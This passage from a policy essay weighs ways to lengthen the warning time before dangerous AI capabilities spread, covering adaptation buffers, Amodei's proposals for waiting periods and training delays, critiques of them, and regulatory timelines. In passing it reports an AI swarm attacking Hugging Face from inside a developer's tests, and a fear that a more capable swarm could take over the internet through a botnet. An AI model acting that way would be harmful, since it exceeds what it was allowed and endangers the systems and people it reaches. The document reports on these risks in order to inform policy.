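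Anthropic's experience is another reason for caution. In informal polls, its staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount. The same would probably be true of governments, where an official who writes a memo in an hour instead of a week may still wait a month for the meeting that discusses it.

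### Using the time before a capability spreads

W can also be made longer. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, described "adaptation buffers" in the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*. An adaptation buffer is the time between when a developer first builds a model with a dangerous capability and when that capability becomes cheap and widely available. Toner argued that society should use this time to prepare its defences, because trying to stop the spread permanently would require increasingly intrusive controls.

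Chinese models lag American ones by about seven months on average, which gives a rough idea of how long a buffer lasts. In one example of a buffer, the organisations that first received Mythos Preview had 40 to 69 days to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own systems before Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. A software company can fix a serious flaw in that time, but a hospital with old equipment often can't.

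Buffers help only with harms that depend on wide access. They would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from inside a developer's own tests. A buffer can also end at once if someone steals a model's weights, and governments lose part of it if the developer doesn't tell them promptly what its model can do.

### Slowing development

Slowing development would lengthen W for many harms at once. In July 2026, employees of AI companies called for this in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog, more than 1,300 people signed it.

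Amodei adopted the phrase in September. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage. He thought that within six to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, but did not propose to halt training. He thought that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He saw little sense in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. After embedded evaluators, his plan calls for companies in democratic countries to adopt common limits, and then for an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He says some forms of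 cooperation between companies would need government support for legal reasons, probably because competition law restricts them.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's proposal, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Speaker Johnson said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, WYSO reports, although Amodei had not asked for one. China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

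The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's answer to the worry about China, which is to restrict its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protect models better against theft, and stop unauthorised distillation. These measures would have to work well, because if the American lead is seven months, a one-year delay would use it up unless Chinese developers slowed down too. Some might, since those that learn from American models would have less to copy.

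On 30 November, Anthropic CEO Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build more advanced ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will begin with a wait of only 14 days. The company also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Anthropic says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

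Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day waiting period after each model's training hopelessly inadequate. He assumes six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days each time would then add at most 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Only the longer wait could provide Amodei's extra year, and even that might fall short because developers could keep using older models in the meantime. Regulators would also have to define when a model's training ends and its waiting period begins.

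The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that companies devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety research. Auditors with access to the companies would check that they comply. The companies would also publish the code and outputs from this research, with limited exceptions, which would discourage them from passing off ordinary development as safety work. The government would adjust the minimum as it measured new capabilities. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and permanently ban superintelligent AI.

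### What would an extra year or two change?

Suppose a harm is 12 months away, the later end of Amodei's range for the botnet. An extra year or two would increase W to 24 or 36 months. The table compares these values with how long past responses took, mostly counting from a proposal or bill.

| Response | Time taken | W = 12 months | W = 24 months | W = 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code for general-purpose AI | 9 months | In time | In time | In time |
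| California SB 53 | 12 months | Barely in time | In time | In time |
| New York RAISE Act | 22 months | Too late | In time | In time |
| Take It Down Act, including platform duties | 23 months | Too late | Barely in time | In time |
| Typical ISO standard | 36 months | Too late | Too late | Borderline |
| Average US rule in GAO's sample | 52 months | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| EU AI Act, proposal to enforcement | 63 months | Too late | Too late | Too late |

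The first extra year makes the most difference because it leaves enough time for a state law like New York's or a narrow federal statute. The second mainly allows for legislative delays. Even two extra years would not be enough for a law as broad as the AI Act, so legislators would still have to start work on such laws well before the warning.

A slowdown would also keep the evidence behind a measure current for longer. If the doubling time rose from four months to eight, time horizons would grow about 4.8-fold during the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay, instead of 23-fold. If the doubling time fell to two months, they would grow 512-fold.

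A mandatory slowdown would have to take effect in time. If the SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth began 18 months after enactment, like most of the bill, they would be too late for a harm 12 months away. Amodei acknowledges that "passing laws can take time" and wants companies to set voluntary standards in parallel. Companies could start immediately, but the waiting period and training delay Anthropic announced in November total only about eight weeks for its next model.
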